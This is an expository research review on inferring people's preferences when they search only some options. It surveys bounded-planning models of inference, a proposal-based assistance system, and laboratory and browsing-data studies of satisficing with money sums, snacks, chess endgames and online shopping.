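Better models of people seem worth building. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the inferred reward steadily improved as the model came closer to how people behaved. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that the Boltzmann formula also tolerates quite a range of errors, while the assumption that people choose optimally tolerates none.

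Instead of assuming one set of options, a learner can infer which options the person considered along with their preferences. In the three-draft example, if the learner starts with a 50% chance that the person thought of z, whatever their weights, then after one correction it assigns 58% probability to the wrong weights, compared with 92% when it assumed the person had thought of z. It also lowers the chance that the person thought of z to 28%, because someone who had thought of it would often have returned it.

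The learner's conclusion then depends on what it assumes about the person's habits. If it assumes that the person thinks of such drafts either every time or never, it gives the right weights a probability of 54% after three corrections. If it assumes that thinking of them is a separate coin toss each time, it gives the wrong weights a probability of 74%. The first assumption does better because one habit explains all three oversights, which would be an unlikely coincidence if they were separate. The learner can't tell from the corrections which assumption is true, so the choice has to be based on knowledge about how people search.

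Two older projects worked out how to do this kind of inference for people who plan several steps ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. In one example, a player in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. The player uses their only key on the first door and gets stuck, because they didn't look far enough ahead to see that they needed two more keys. An observer can still tell which gem they wanted.

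In the model, the player searches for a plan with A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes, but examines only a limited number of positions. This limit is random and varies each time they plan. They then carry out the partial plan towards the most promising position they found, and search again when it runs out. The learner, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, works backwards from the player's moves:

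1. Start with a collection of guesses, each with a possible goal.
2. For each guess, simulate a limited search and the partial plan it would produce.
3. After each move, give more weight to the guesses that predicted it.
4. Extend a guess's plan only when the player's moves have gone beyond it.
5. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, replace the poor ones and try out new goals and plans.

The fourth step saves a great deal of computing because the learner never has to find the best plan for every goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this learner with two learners based on the Boltzmann formula. The first had to work out good behaviour for every goal by itself. The second, unrealistically, knew in advance which positions the player would visit. The table shows how often each learner ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the moves.

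| Task | Possible goals | Search model | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The large gains over the ordinary Boltzmann learner come mostly from better computation. On the gem and server tasks, that learner did no better than guessing because its calculations never converged. The version with advance knowledge beat the search model on all four tasks, by between 5 and 19 percentage points, even though a program using the search model had generated the imperfect moves. So these figures are a good argument for the algorithm, but they don't show that modelling limited search leads to better conclusions about what someone wants.

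A small pilot study gives better evidence for the search model itself. Eight people watched ten sequences of moves, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the player wanted. The search model's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann learner with advance knowledge. When a player turned back for a forgotten key, for example, the Boltzmann learner treated this as random error and kept its earlier guess. This shows that people interpret others as limited planners, but not necessarily that people are limited planners. The researchers also tested the search model on moves by five human players, and it found the goal 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the word task. They didn't report how a Boltzmann learner did on the same moves.

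### Measuring how long people search

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, let the learner infer how much searching each person does. They call this amount the person's inference budget. The probability of an action is an average over the possible budgets:

P(action) = Σ P(budget b) × P(action, if the search stops after b steps)

The learner adjusts both the budget probabilities and the utility function to fit the person's behaviour as closely as possible. Running a separate search for each budget would take a lot of computation, so Jacob and colleagues use search methods that can stop at any point and give their best answer so far. A single run of 20 steps then also produces the answers for every shorter budget.

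The first test used a maze with five exits of different value. Simulated people looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The new model predicted 44% of their next moves correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and at most 16% for models with a fixed budget. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model did not meaningfully distinguish people who looked 1 step ahead from those who looked 20.

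This is the clearest gain over a Boltzmann model in either project, but the simulated people followed the same model that the learner was fitting. Even under these ideal conditions, the learner estimated how far people looked more accurately than what they wanted. Its budget estimates were nearly perfect, so Jacob and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors came from the values it inferred for the exits.

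The gain almost disappeared on data from real people. One data set came from 948 games in which one player describes a colour and the other has to pick it out from three. With a separate budget for each level of skill, the new model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann model. With budgets fitted by the difficulty of the round instead, the new model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model, 82.7% against 83.5%. A model that took every description literally scored 83.3%.

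In chess, the new model predicted 44.2% of human moves, while a rival search model, which varied how far players relied on their first instincts, predicted 43.8%. The inferred budgets did make sense, because they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. But nearly all chess players want to win, so the learner didn't have to distinguish a short search from an unusual preference, as it would when learning from a person's edits to a report.

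### Models of attention and memory

Among more recent work on other limits on thinking, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the idea of a searched set, although its simulated drivers overlook objects on the road rather than options. Each driver pays attention to some of the objects and drives as well as possible, as if the others weren't there. Which objects a driver notices depends on how useful each is for planning, the effort of tracking it, and habits such as ignoring ice.

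The learner estimates these habits from the driver's routes. With 125 routes from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered the tendencies to notice or ignore ice and traffic cones well, but those for parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers nearly always paid attention to parked cars, whatever their habits, so their routes revealed little about those habits. Oversights seem easier to detect when their consequences are minor enough that people make them often.

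Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain the routes without assuming limited attention. They gave a standard learner the true penalties for hitting things and let it add a liking for ice, random errors and impatience. Even the best fit was poor. The real driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the destination. So in this case, adding a liking for ice couldn't account for the driver's oversight. This doesn't contradict the proof that any behaviour can fit any preferences, because that proof allows any kind of planning, while this learner had to assume that the driver sees everything.

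In a second test, the method used about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers in real traffic scenes to recover their habits. Both tests assumed that the learner already knew what the drivers wanted. That is reasonable on a road, where everyone wants to avoid a crash, but a learner that receives corrections usually has to find out a person's habits and what the person wants at the same time.

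Forgetting is another reason someone might not consider an option. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on faulty memories. In simulations of a small maze, the learner needed fewer than 100 steps to work out how quickly the person forgets. It was given information about how the maze worked and the type of forgetting, and only had to estimate how severe the forgetting was.

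*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers both preferences and limits. Its model of choice in repeated games allows for random lapses, a habit of repeating earlier moves, and a mixture of planning to the end of the game and planning one step ahead. The subjects were language models rather than people. The method also starts by assuming that preferences and limits are independent, as the learner with the 50% chance did above. This may be wrong for people, since someone who cares a lot about accuracy will probably search harder for accurate drafts.

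A learner can also choose situations that make a person's limits easier to infer, which is the aim of *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that asks people to compare two movements and ignores any feature they probably didn't attend to. But the robot decides which features to ignore before it asks, so its assumption about attention could still be wrong.

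### Proposals that people can evaluate

If the system has found a better draft than the person has, it could propose it, but the person might reject it because checking a complete rewrite is too much work. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) studies a system that takes this into account. In this setting, called ProSE (proposal-based sequential assistance), the system suggests a change to the current version, the person accepts or rejects it, and this repeats a fixed number of times. The system is judged by the value of the final version.

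The probability that the person accepts a change from y to y′ is

P(accept) = σ(κ × [U(x, y′) − U(x, y) − ρ × g(d)])

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The distance d measures how different the two versions are, and g turns this into the difficulty of evaluating the change. In the experiments g(d) is usually d², so a change three times as large is nine times as hard to evaluate. ρ measures how much this difficulty deters the person, and κ measures how consistently they respond to the balance of gain and difficulty.

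Suppose that in the three-draft example, ȳ is at distance 1 from the first draft and z is at distance 3, with ρ = 1 and κ = 1. The person would gain 5 from z, but the difficulty is 9, so they accept it only 2% of the time. They accept ȳ, which gains 2 at a difficulty of 1, 73% of the time. If z is at distance 2 from ȳ, they then accept z 27% of the time. Proposing ȳ first therefore gives about a 20% chance of reaching z in two steps, compared with 2% for proposing z directly.

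In this model, a person may reject a proposal because they dislike it or because they can't evaluate it. A learner that ignores the second possibility will conclude that a person who rejects z dislikes it, which is the same error the three-draft learner makes. To tell the two explanations apart, the system needs to know ρ, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the person will probably reject the proposals that are most informative about ρ. Whatever their ρ, people may accept small changes and will reject huge ones, so both are less informative. In one of the paper's examples, the person is more likely than not to accept changes up to a distance of 2, but the most informative distance is about 3, where they accept only 17% of the time.

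The planner, PROSE-PLAN, keeps a probability for each combination of preferences, ρ and κ. For every possible proposal, it computes how an acceptance or a rejection would change those probabilities, and what it would propose next in each case. It picks the proposal with the best expected result after two steps.

In the main test, a short corridor led to four branches, and each simulated user wanted to reach the end of one of them. PROSE-PLAN could make five proposals. When changes were hard to evaluate, it got 51.5% of users to their goal, compared with 21.5% for a planner that learned the same things about the user but planned only one step ahead, and 20% for one that assumed a typical user. Both of these other planners mostly proposed the far end of a branch, and users rejected more than nine in ten of those proposals. When changes were easier to evaluate, PROSE-PLAN had no advantage over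 them.

An appendix reports a planner that did much better still, with 76.5%. It also looked two steps ahead and learned from each real response, but its planning ignored what it might learn from future responses. So in this task, looking ahead and allowing for the difficulty of evaluation improved the results, but it made them worse to choose proposals partly for what they would reveal. Zhu and colleagues argue that the users' ordinary responses were already informative enough.

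A second task isolated the value of learning. The planner could make two proposals to get the user to one of two goals, and it could use the first for a less valuable step that would reveal which goal the user wanted. PROSE-PLAN always did this and succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the planner that had done best on the first task. Whether it helps to test a user with a proposal they may reject therefore depends heavily on the task.

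All of these simulated users followed the acceptance formula exactly, and the planner knew the formula. Zhu and colleagues point out that distance is a crude measure of difficulty, since a small change to a program can be hard to check if many other parts depend on it. The users could only accept or reject, not return a version of their own. A real person who finds a rewrite too long to check might copy one good paragraph from it into the old draft, and a system that recorded only a rejection would miss the most useful part of the response.

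## Laboratory experiments on how people search among options

The programmers in these studies decided what the simulated people would overlook. To study how real people search, experimenters need options whose value they know but participants have to work out.

For *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin had students choose from lists of money prizes written as sums in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each list had 10, 20 or 40 prizes, and each sum had either 3 or 7 additions and subtractions. Prizes averaged about $4, but a few were worth much more, up to $35. Students could take as long as they liked to choose one, and they received the prizes they had chosen in two randomly drawn rounds. Since nearly everyone prefers more money to less, choosing a smaller prize was a mistake rather than an unusual taste.

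The 22 students made 657 choices and missed the best prize 38% of the time. On average they lost $3.12 per round, or 17% of what the best prize was worth.

| Prizes in the list | Missed the best, 3 operations | Missed the best, 7 operations | Average loss, 3 operations | Average loss, 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% | $0.41 | $1.69 |
| 20 | 22% | 56% | $1.10 | $4.00 |
| 40 | 29% | 65% | $2.30 | $7.12 |

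A learner that assumed the students had considered every prize would wrongly infer from each miss that the student prefers at least one smaller prize to a larger one. In the hardest condition, it would make this error on 65% of choices.

Each round began with an option worth $0 already selected. If we treat that option as the proposal, the students' "corrections" achieved about 83% of the possible gain, which would be a high α in coactive learning. But a proposal worth nothing is easy to improve, so we can't infer from this figure how much people would improve a good one.

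### Provisional choices

A final choice doesn't show whether someone missed a better prize or miscalculated its value. In a second task, 76 students saw the same kinds of lists but could change their selection at any time over two minutes. The computer paid the prize selected at a random moment, and the students learned which moment only after the round. A student who had found a $9 prize and wanted to keep looking therefore had a good reason to select it straight away. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the 76 said they had always kept their preferred option selected.

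If people work out the value of prizes correctly, one at a time, and keep the best so far, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the last. Caplin and colleagues measured how much of each student's record fitted this pattern, then compared it with 1,000 simulated records of random switching. By this test, 68 of the 76 students were searching sequentially. With 40 complicated prizes, students found the best one only 23% of the time, but 86% of their selections fitted the pattern.

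Each switch is much like a correction, because the student replaces one option with another that they think is better. Students switched to a worse prize in only 10% of rounds, or roughly 15% if we exclude the third of rounds with no switch after the first selection. This is good evidence for the bounded reading, which infers only that the new option is better than the old one. The reading may work less well for other corrections, since two sums of money are easier to compare than two drafts of a letter.

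### Overlooking or miscalculating

Perhaps the students did consider every prize and made errors in their arithmetic. Caplin and colleagues tested this with a model in which a student sees the value of each prize plus a random error, then picks whichever looks highest. They drew the errors from an extreme value distribution, which makes the model identical to the Boltzmann formula over the full option set. Larger errors correspond to a lower β:

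β ≈ 1.28 / (standard deviation of the errors)

In the provisional-choice task, the estimated standard deviation was $1.91 for lists of 10 simple prizes and $7.25 for lists of 40 complicated ones. These give β = 0.67 and β = 0.18 per dollar. These values imply that a student choosing between two prizes that differ by $5 would pick the better one 97% of the time with the simple lists and 71% of the time with the complicated ones.

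The researchers reject this model for three reasons. First, the errors seem too large. Even with 40 simple prizes, the range within one standard deviation either way is about $7 wide, while the average prize is worth $4. Second, in all six conditions, people who made errors this large would switch to worse prizes more often than the students did. Third, choices simulated from the fitted model were better than the students' actual choices. With 40 complicated prizes, the simulated students missed the best one 44% of the time and lost $2.48, while the real students missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30.

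The third reason is hard to accept. When researchers fit a Boltzmann model by maximum likelihood, they choose the β that makes the average value of the model's choices equal the average value of the real choices. The simulated and real losses should therefore be nearly the same in every condition. A gap of almost $6 suggests that the simulation used smaller errors than the estimates imply, or that the researchers fitted the model in some way the paper doesn't describe.

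The argument from switches holds even if the simulated errors were too small. Larger errors would produce even more switches to worse prizes, which would make the model fit the students less well.

So a Boltzmann model over the full list can match how much money people lose but wrongly attribute the losses to poor comparisons. The students mostly compared well but didn't look far enough. They did make some comparison errors, and with lists of 40, the share of selections that fitted the sequential pattern fell from 95% to 86% as the sums got longer. A better model would have the student choose only among the options searched, with a β that depends on how hard those options are to evaluate.

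### When people stop

To test satisficing, Caplin and colleagues looked for a value at which students stopped searching. In their model, a student holding a prize worth v stops with probability Φ(v − s), where s is the stopping level. At s the student stops half the time, and at a dollar more they stop 84% of the time. These are the estimates from the provisional-choice task:

| Operations in each sum | List of 10 prizes | List of 20 prizes | List of 40 prizes |
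|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9.54 | $11.18 | $15.54 |
| 7 | $6.36 | $9.95 | $10.84 |

The stopping level falls when the sums get harder and rises when the list gets longer. (One sentence in the accepted draft's introduction describes it as rising with complexity, but the draft's tables and later discussion contradict this. Healy's 2026 lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, give the same estimates as the table.) The rule correctly described 78% to 90% of students' decisions to stop or continue, depending on the condition, compared with 50% for random stopping.

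A fixed time budget would not explain these results, because students who happened to find a valuable prize first stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took longest.

The stopping levels only partly match what would be best for the students. Dean shows that the optimal rule is to keep looking while the expected improvement from one more option exceeds the cost of examining it. Harder sums take more effort, so students should settle for less, and they did. But the length of the list should make no difference, because the next prize is just as likely to be good in a short list as in a long one. In the original task, without random payment times, the stopping level for simple prizes rose from $10.05 with 10 options to $16.38 with 40. Both levels would be optimal only if working out one more sum cost a student about 32 cents in the short list and 6 cents in the long one.

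Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were following a habit from everyday life, where searching further through a large set helps people learn what is available. But in the experiment, the instructions had already shown them the distribution of prizes. Whatever the reason, a threshold measured in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, someone who accepts a mediocre hotel from a list of ten might reject it from a list of forty.

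Stopping also weakens the assumption that people will always improve a proposal that isn't the best. In the original task with 40 complicated prizes, the stopping level was $10.39, so a student holding a $12 prize would stop about 95% of the time, even though the best prize was worth about $17 on average. A system that proposed the $12 prize might therefore get no correction, although the student found this prize by searching and might be more suspicious of a proposed one.

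It is less clear whether people lower their standards as they search. In the provisional-choice task, a new selection became less likely to affect the payment over time, so the optimal threshold for stopping fell. The students' choices showed no sign of such a fall. Assuming a falling threshold led to false comparisons between prizes 32% of the time, compared with 24% for a fixed one. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, found that participants' thresholds fell sharply over time, even though a constant threshold would have earned the most. People who search this way may, like the homeowner, end up with something worse than an option they rejected earlier.

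### Which options people reach first

If people stop searching early, their choices depend on where they start. In the provisional-choice task, 53% of the students worked mainly from the top of the screen to the bottom. These students were less likely to find the best prize the further down it was, while its position made little difference to the others. When the sums were complicated, even the top-to-bottom searchers seem to have skipped some prizes.

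In another experiment, 21 students chose from lists that mixed easy and hard sums. They tended to look at the easy ones first, although they had been told that difficulty was unrelated to value. If people edit text this way, they will think of simple fixes before difficult ones, and a learner that doesn't account for this may infer that they care mostly about spelling.

Time pressure and incentives also affected how often students found the best prize. Averaged over the six conditions, students missed it 34% of the time in the original task and 40% when the researchers added a two-minute limit. They missed it 44% of the time in the provisional-choice task, which had the same limit but gave them less reason to continue searching. How many options people search therefore depends partly on how the task rewards them, even when their preferences stay the same.

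### Snacks in three seconds

Provisional choices don't record sums that a student may have worked out without selecting them. Eye tracking gives a more complete record. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues asked 41 hungry Caltech students to rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5. The students then chose from displays of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, with three seconds for each choice. At the end, one round was drawn at random. Students could eat the snack they had chosen in that round, or lost $3 if they had been too slow.

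| Snacks shown | Average number looked at | Chose the best snack they had seen | Expected if choosing at random among those seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% | 30% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% | 20% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% | 18% |

When shown 16 snacks, the students looked at only about a third of the display, and they saw the best snack 43% of the time. Their choices among the snacks they had seen were much better than chance, as bounded search predicts, but well short of perfect.

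Forgetting seems to explain part of the shortfall. Students chose the best snack 83% of the time when it was the last new one they looked at, but only 38% of the time when they had looked at it four snacks earlier. They may have forgotten where it was rather than how much they liked it, because they were good at judging whether a new snack beat the best one so far. The equation for bounded search treats the searched set as fixed, but an option someone considered early may no longer be available to them when they choose.

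Students looked at the snacks in an order that was nearly random with respect to how much they liked them. On a scale where 0 is the average snack on the display and 1 is the best, the snacks they looked at scored between 0.07 and 0.10 on average, and the scores did not improve as the search went on. Peripheral vision apparently helped students find better snacks only a little.

Location had a much larger effect. The students had to look at a cross in the middle of the screen before each display appeared, and with 9 or 16 snacks, 95% of first looks went to the centre. With 9 snacks, they chose the middle one about 60% more often than the average snack. The researchers had placed the snacks at random, so taste can't explain this. Students' choices scored 0.91 on the same scale when their favourites happened to be where they looked most, and 0.30 when their least favourite snacks were there.

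A vending machine usually keeps each snack in the same place. If pretzels are always in the middle, the sales records will make them look more popular than they are, and collecting more records will not correct the mistake.

Reutskaja and colleagues tested two simple stopping rules. If looking has no downside, people should almost always go on until they have seen everything or run out of time. A strict satisficer should never stop at a snack below their threshold and always stop at one above it. The students became gradually more likely to stop as they saw more snacks and as the value of the current snack rose, which fits neither rule. Even a snack with one of the highest ratings ended the search no more than half the time, including when more than a second remained.

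Some of this gradual pattern could come from averaging over people with different thresholds. If one person stops at any snack rated 2 or higher and another only at 4 or higher, their average rate of stopping would rise in steps. But averaging doesn't easily explain why students so often kept looking after finding a snack with a top rating.

The researchers prefer a hybrid rule, in which the chance of stopping rises with the time elapsed and the value of the best snack seen so far. The person then usually picks that snack, which may mean going back to an earlier one. Simulations of this rule reproduced the students' response times and the quality of their choices fairly well. But the researchers had tuned the simulations to match those two measures, so the pattern of stopping is better evidence for the rule.

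### More snacks and no time limit

Thomas et al., in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, removed the time limit and showed larger displays. Each of the 49 participants made 200 choices from displays of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks. Participants still didn't look at every snack, and they looked at a smaller share of the larger displays. In 84% of choices, they picked the best-rated snack they had seen, and this rate hardly changed with the size of the display.

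A strict satisficer takes the first acceptable snack, so unless they have searched the whole display, the snack they choose should be the last one they looked at. In trials where people left some snacks unseen, they chose the last one they looked at only 44% of the time. More often they went back to an earlier snack, which a strict satisficer would have taken when they first saw it.

Without time pressure, the search was somewhat less random. People were two percentage points more likely to look at a snack for each extra point in its rating on the seven-point scale. They tended to start in the centre, move to the top left and work downwards, but position had no clear effect on which snack they chose. The strong location effects in the three-second experiment may therefore depend on time pressure.

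Thomas et al. also compared models in which people only need to see a snack to consider it with models in which a snack also gains value while they look at it. The second kind fitted better for 82% to 94% of people, depending on the size of the display. In one model of the second kind, a snack counted for only about 60% of its value, on average, while the person was looking elsewhere.

This result suggests that looking at an option makes people value it more, but people also look longer at what they are about to choose, and the researchers didn't control where anyone looked. If attention does add value, people editing a draft could favour what it proposes because they spend most of their time looking at it. Whether an option was searched would then be a matter of degree.

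No stopping rule was clearly best. At every display size, a version of the hybrid rule best described the choices and response times of the largest share of people, between 39% and 65%. Under the main alternative, evidence for each snack builds up relative to the others until one is far enough ahead. This alternative fitted the choices and times about equally well, and it better reproduced the link between how long people looked at a snack and whether they chose it.

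The snack experiments contradict strict satisficing, while the experiment with sums mostly supports it. The sums gave people more reason to stop because each one took work, whereas people can recognise a familiar chocolate bar at a glance. The methods also differ. Caplin and colleagues allowed for noise in the stopping level, so their "satisficing" was already probabilistic, and they couldn't detect when students looked at further sums without selecting them. In both kinds of experiment, finding something good makes people more likely to stop but doesn't guarantee it.

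### A test with chess players

Chess is a little closer to editing, because the player sees the board but isn't given a list of moves to choose from. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, used endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved. The researchers therefore knew whether each legal move wins, draws or loses with correct play, even when the players didn't.

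Their test measures how often players choose the other winning moves when one winning move becomes harder to evaluate. Suppose there are three winning moves and a satisficer examines them in random order, recognising each as good enough 90% of the time and playing the last one if they reject all three. Overall, they play each move a third of the time. If one move becomes harder, so that they recognise it only 60% of the time, they play it 22% of the time and each of the others 39%, because they often pass over the hard move and go on to another.

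A maximiser who evaluates all three moves and plays the one that looks best will do the opposite. If one move is much harder to judge than the others, the player will overestimate its value about half the time, and it will then look best. The player will choose each of the other two moves only about a quarter of the time.

In an online experiment, nearly 4,000 chess players judged moves less accurately when the win was further away or the opponent had more possible replies. Salant and Spenkuch used these two measures of difficulty to study about 227 million moves from games on Lichess. When one winning move was harder to judge, players chose the other winning moves more often, as satisficing predicts. The researchers could reject maximisation for more than 80% of players with at least 1,000 recorded choices.

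Endgames are an unusually favourable setting for satisficing. On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 available moves were winning, and all of these lead to the same result with correct play, so a player gains nothing by searching beyond the first one. Players also took only 1.7 seconds per move on average. An editor who stops at the first acceptable sentence, by contrast, may miss a much better one.

Salant and Spenkuch's test also allows for a maximiser who considers only some of the moves, but it assumes that a move's difficulty doesn't affect whether the player considers it. The behaviour of the students who started with the easy sums suggests that this assumption can fail. If players tend to overlook difficult moves, making one move harder will make them more likely to choose the others, even if they always choose the best of the moves they consider. The chess data are therefore evidence against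 players considering every move, but they can't distinguish a satisficer from a player who chooses the best move from a set of mostly easy ones.

### Inferring preferences from where people look

Even when a learner can see what a person looked at, leaving out everything else can make its predictions worse. Yang, Toubia and de Jong found this in *A Bounded Rationality Model of Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement*.

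One study analysed 70 people's choices among laptops. Each of the 20 questions showed four laptops in a table with six rows, one for each feature, such as processor speed, price or length of antivirus subscription. Participants looked at about 70% of the cells. They ignored a whole laptop only 1% of the time and a whole feature 4% of the time, so most of the information they missed was about laptops they had considered. The set of options a person has searched therefore has no clear boundary in this task, because they can look at some of a laptop's features without seeing its price.

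The researchers compared three ways of estimating how much each person valued each feature:

- The standard model assumes that the person read every cell.
- A second model counts only the cells that the eye tracker recorded.
- Their own model also explains why people looked where they did. At each moment, the person either reads another cell, if what they might learn seems worth the effort, or stops and chooses.

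They fitted each model to a person's earlier answers and used it to predict the last four. Their own model predicted best. It did about as well with 8 questions as the standard model did with 12, and about as well with 12 as the standard model did with 16. The model that counted only the recorded cells did worse than the one that assumed people had read everything.

The reason is that people often skip information because they don't care about it. If someone never reads the antivirus row, the question gives the second model no information about how much they value antivirus software, while the researchers' model treats the omission as evidence that they value it little. Across the six features, a feature's share of looks closely tracked its estimated importance (a rank correlation of 0.89).

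This complicates repairing the Boltzmann formula by summing over the searched set, because the learner may need to know whether a person left something out on purpose, as well as what they left out. The laptop buyers could see the antivirus row and decide not to read it, whereas a customer who never scrolled down to a film made no such decision about it. Both can happen in text editing, where someone may leave the footnotes alone because they don't care about them, or keep the order of the sections because they never thought of changing it.

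### From a display to a draft

In the laboratory tasks with sums, snacks and laptops, every option was on the screen, and the chess players had only about 20 legal moves to find. An editor, however, starts from one draft and has to come up with the alternatives. None of these experiments measures how people do that or how far they move from the draft.

Research on the status quo, the option a person already has, provides some evidence about starting points. *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias* (Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu, 2017) presents a model in which the status quo affects both what people notice and what they prefer. The model explains why people stick with the status quo more often when there are more alternatives, and why introducing a status quo can change their choice between two other options. In the paper's laboratory experiments, neither attention nor preference alone could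 explain the effects of the status quo.

If a proposed draft works like a status quo, it may narrow the person's search and also seem more attractive to them. Accepting the draft would then be weaker evidence that they like it. Correcting it would still show that they prefer the new version, and might be stronger evidence because they had to overcome a bias towards the old one. But this extrapolates from choices among ready-made options. Unlike someone choosing from a display, a person correcting a draft can reuse parts of it in the replacement, as when an editor keeps four of its five paragraphs.

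Oversights may also be more random in these displays than in editing. Reutskaja and colleagues shuffled the snacks, so a student who missed the peanuts in one round would probably see them in another. Over many rounds, the student would still tend to choose their favorite snacks most often, and a learner that ignored limited search could rank the snacks roughly correctly. An editor who never thinks of restructuring a report misses that option every time, so more corrections won't help the learner.

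A closer experiment would give people different drafts of the same text at random and ask each person to improve theirs. Everyone would then read the finished versions, without being told who wrote them, and pick the one they like best. If people stay close to their starting drafts but often prefer a version that started from another draft, the starting point limited what they thought of. If they prefer their own version even when they don't recognise it, their corrections are a better guide to their taste than limited search would suggest.

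## Browsing records of how shoppers search

Outside the laboratory, shoppers have to find their options themselves. Records of web browsing show which shops or products a person opened before buying something with their own money, but not what they noticed on each page or what they wanted. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, adds that a person can visit a website without understanding what is on it.

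### How many shops people visit

*Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing Behavior* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) is the best-known study of this kind. It uses records from ComScore, a market research company that routed its panel members' web traffic through its own servers. The panel had 100,000 people in 2002 and about 52,000 in 2004, who made roughly 15,600 book purchases. For each purchase, the study counts the online bookshops the buyer had visited in the previous seven days, with Amazon and Barnes & Noble counted separately and the smaller shops combined into two groups.

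In 76% of purchases, the buyer had visited only one shop. Buyers paid an average of $2.60 more than the lowest price available for the same book.

Sullivan (2023), in *Sources of limited consideration and market power in e-commerce*, found even less comparison among people buying contact lenses in 2007 and 2008. Lenses are a good test because an American prescription names the brand, so a shopper who visits two websites is almost certainly comparing shops rather than products. Three retailers made about 95% of the sales, but in 83% of searches the shopper visited only one of them. In 70% of purchases, another of the three sold the same lenses for less, and buyers paid 16% above the lowest price on average.

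These figures agree with the laboratory experiments, in which people also examined only some of the options. But someone who visits only one shop may still look at many products. Sullivan found that the median visit to Amazon before a book purchase lasted about half an hour and covered 39 pages, compared with 6 minutes and 12 pages for a contact lens site. Many of the book buyers were presumably choosing a book as well as a shop.

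Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2016), in *Returns to Consumer Search*, used eBay's own records of every search on the site to follow 500,000 people for 30 days. They counted 36 searches for every purchase, but this overstates how much searching a typical purchase took because it includes searches for things people never bought. Even so, the average person repeated the same search on 3.5 separate days, and a month later more than 5% were still repeating a search from the first day, so a seven-day window would miss some of this repeated searching.

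So how much people search depends partly on what counts as an option. A book buyer might visit one shop and look at thirty books there. A learner could then draw reasonable conclusions about the buyer's taste in books, but hardly any about their taste in shops.

### When people stop

De los Santos and colleagues wanted to know how buyers decide when to stop, and they compared two theories. Sequential search is satisficing with a price threshold that balances the expected saving from another visit against its cost. In fixed-sample search, the buyer decides in advance how many shops to visit, visits them all, and then buys from the best. If each visit costs c, they choose the number of shops, k, that minimises

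expected lowest price among k shops + k × c

Suppose a buyer thinks any price between $6 and $12 is equally likely, and each visit costs 75 cents in time and trouble. The expected lowest price is $9 from one shop, $8 from two and $7.50 from three. Adding the cost of the visits gives $9.75, $9.50 and $9.75, so a fixed-sample buyer visits two shops. A sequential buyer with the same cost accepts any price up to $9, because at $9 another visit would save 75 cents on average, which only covers the cost of the visit.

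If the first shop charges $7, the sequential buyer buys the book there. The fixed-sample buyer goes on to a second shop, finds that it charges $10, and returns to the first. So going back to an earlier option is evidence against simple sequential search, as it was against strict satisficing in the snack experiments, unless the buyer has run out of shops to try.

Among book buyers who visited at least two shops, 35% bought from an earlier shop rather than the last one they visited. In 45% of these cases, the buyer hadn't yet tried every shop they were known to have used before. These purchases contradict the simple sequential theory, but they make up only about 4% of all purchases, since most buyers visited one shop and fit either theory. The records also don't show which book someone was looking for on each visit. A person who browsed Amazon for a cookbook on Monday, then looked for a novel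 at Barnes & Noble and bought it from Amazon on Wednesday, would count as returning to an earlier shop.

Returns to an earlier shop have at least two other explanations. One is directed search, in which buyers start with the shops they know they like. Someone who prefers Amazon might find its price disappointing, check Barnes & Noble, find nothing better there, and return to Amazon because they expect to like the remaining shops even less. De los Santos and colleagues acknowledge that a sequential buyer could behave this way.

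The other explanation is that buyers learn about prices as they search. In a working paper of the same title, De los Santos and colleagues (2009) give the example of a buyer who sees a book for $7 at Amazon, visits Barnes & Noble, and then returns to Amazon. The buyer again believes that prices range from $6 to $12. The next shop has a one in six chance of being cheaper and would save the buyer 50 cents on average if it were, so visiting it is worth about 8 cents. A higher price at Barnes & Noble makes low prices seem rarer, so visiting a third shop is worth only about 7 cents. The buyer's behaviour makes sense if each visit costs them between 7 and 8 cents.

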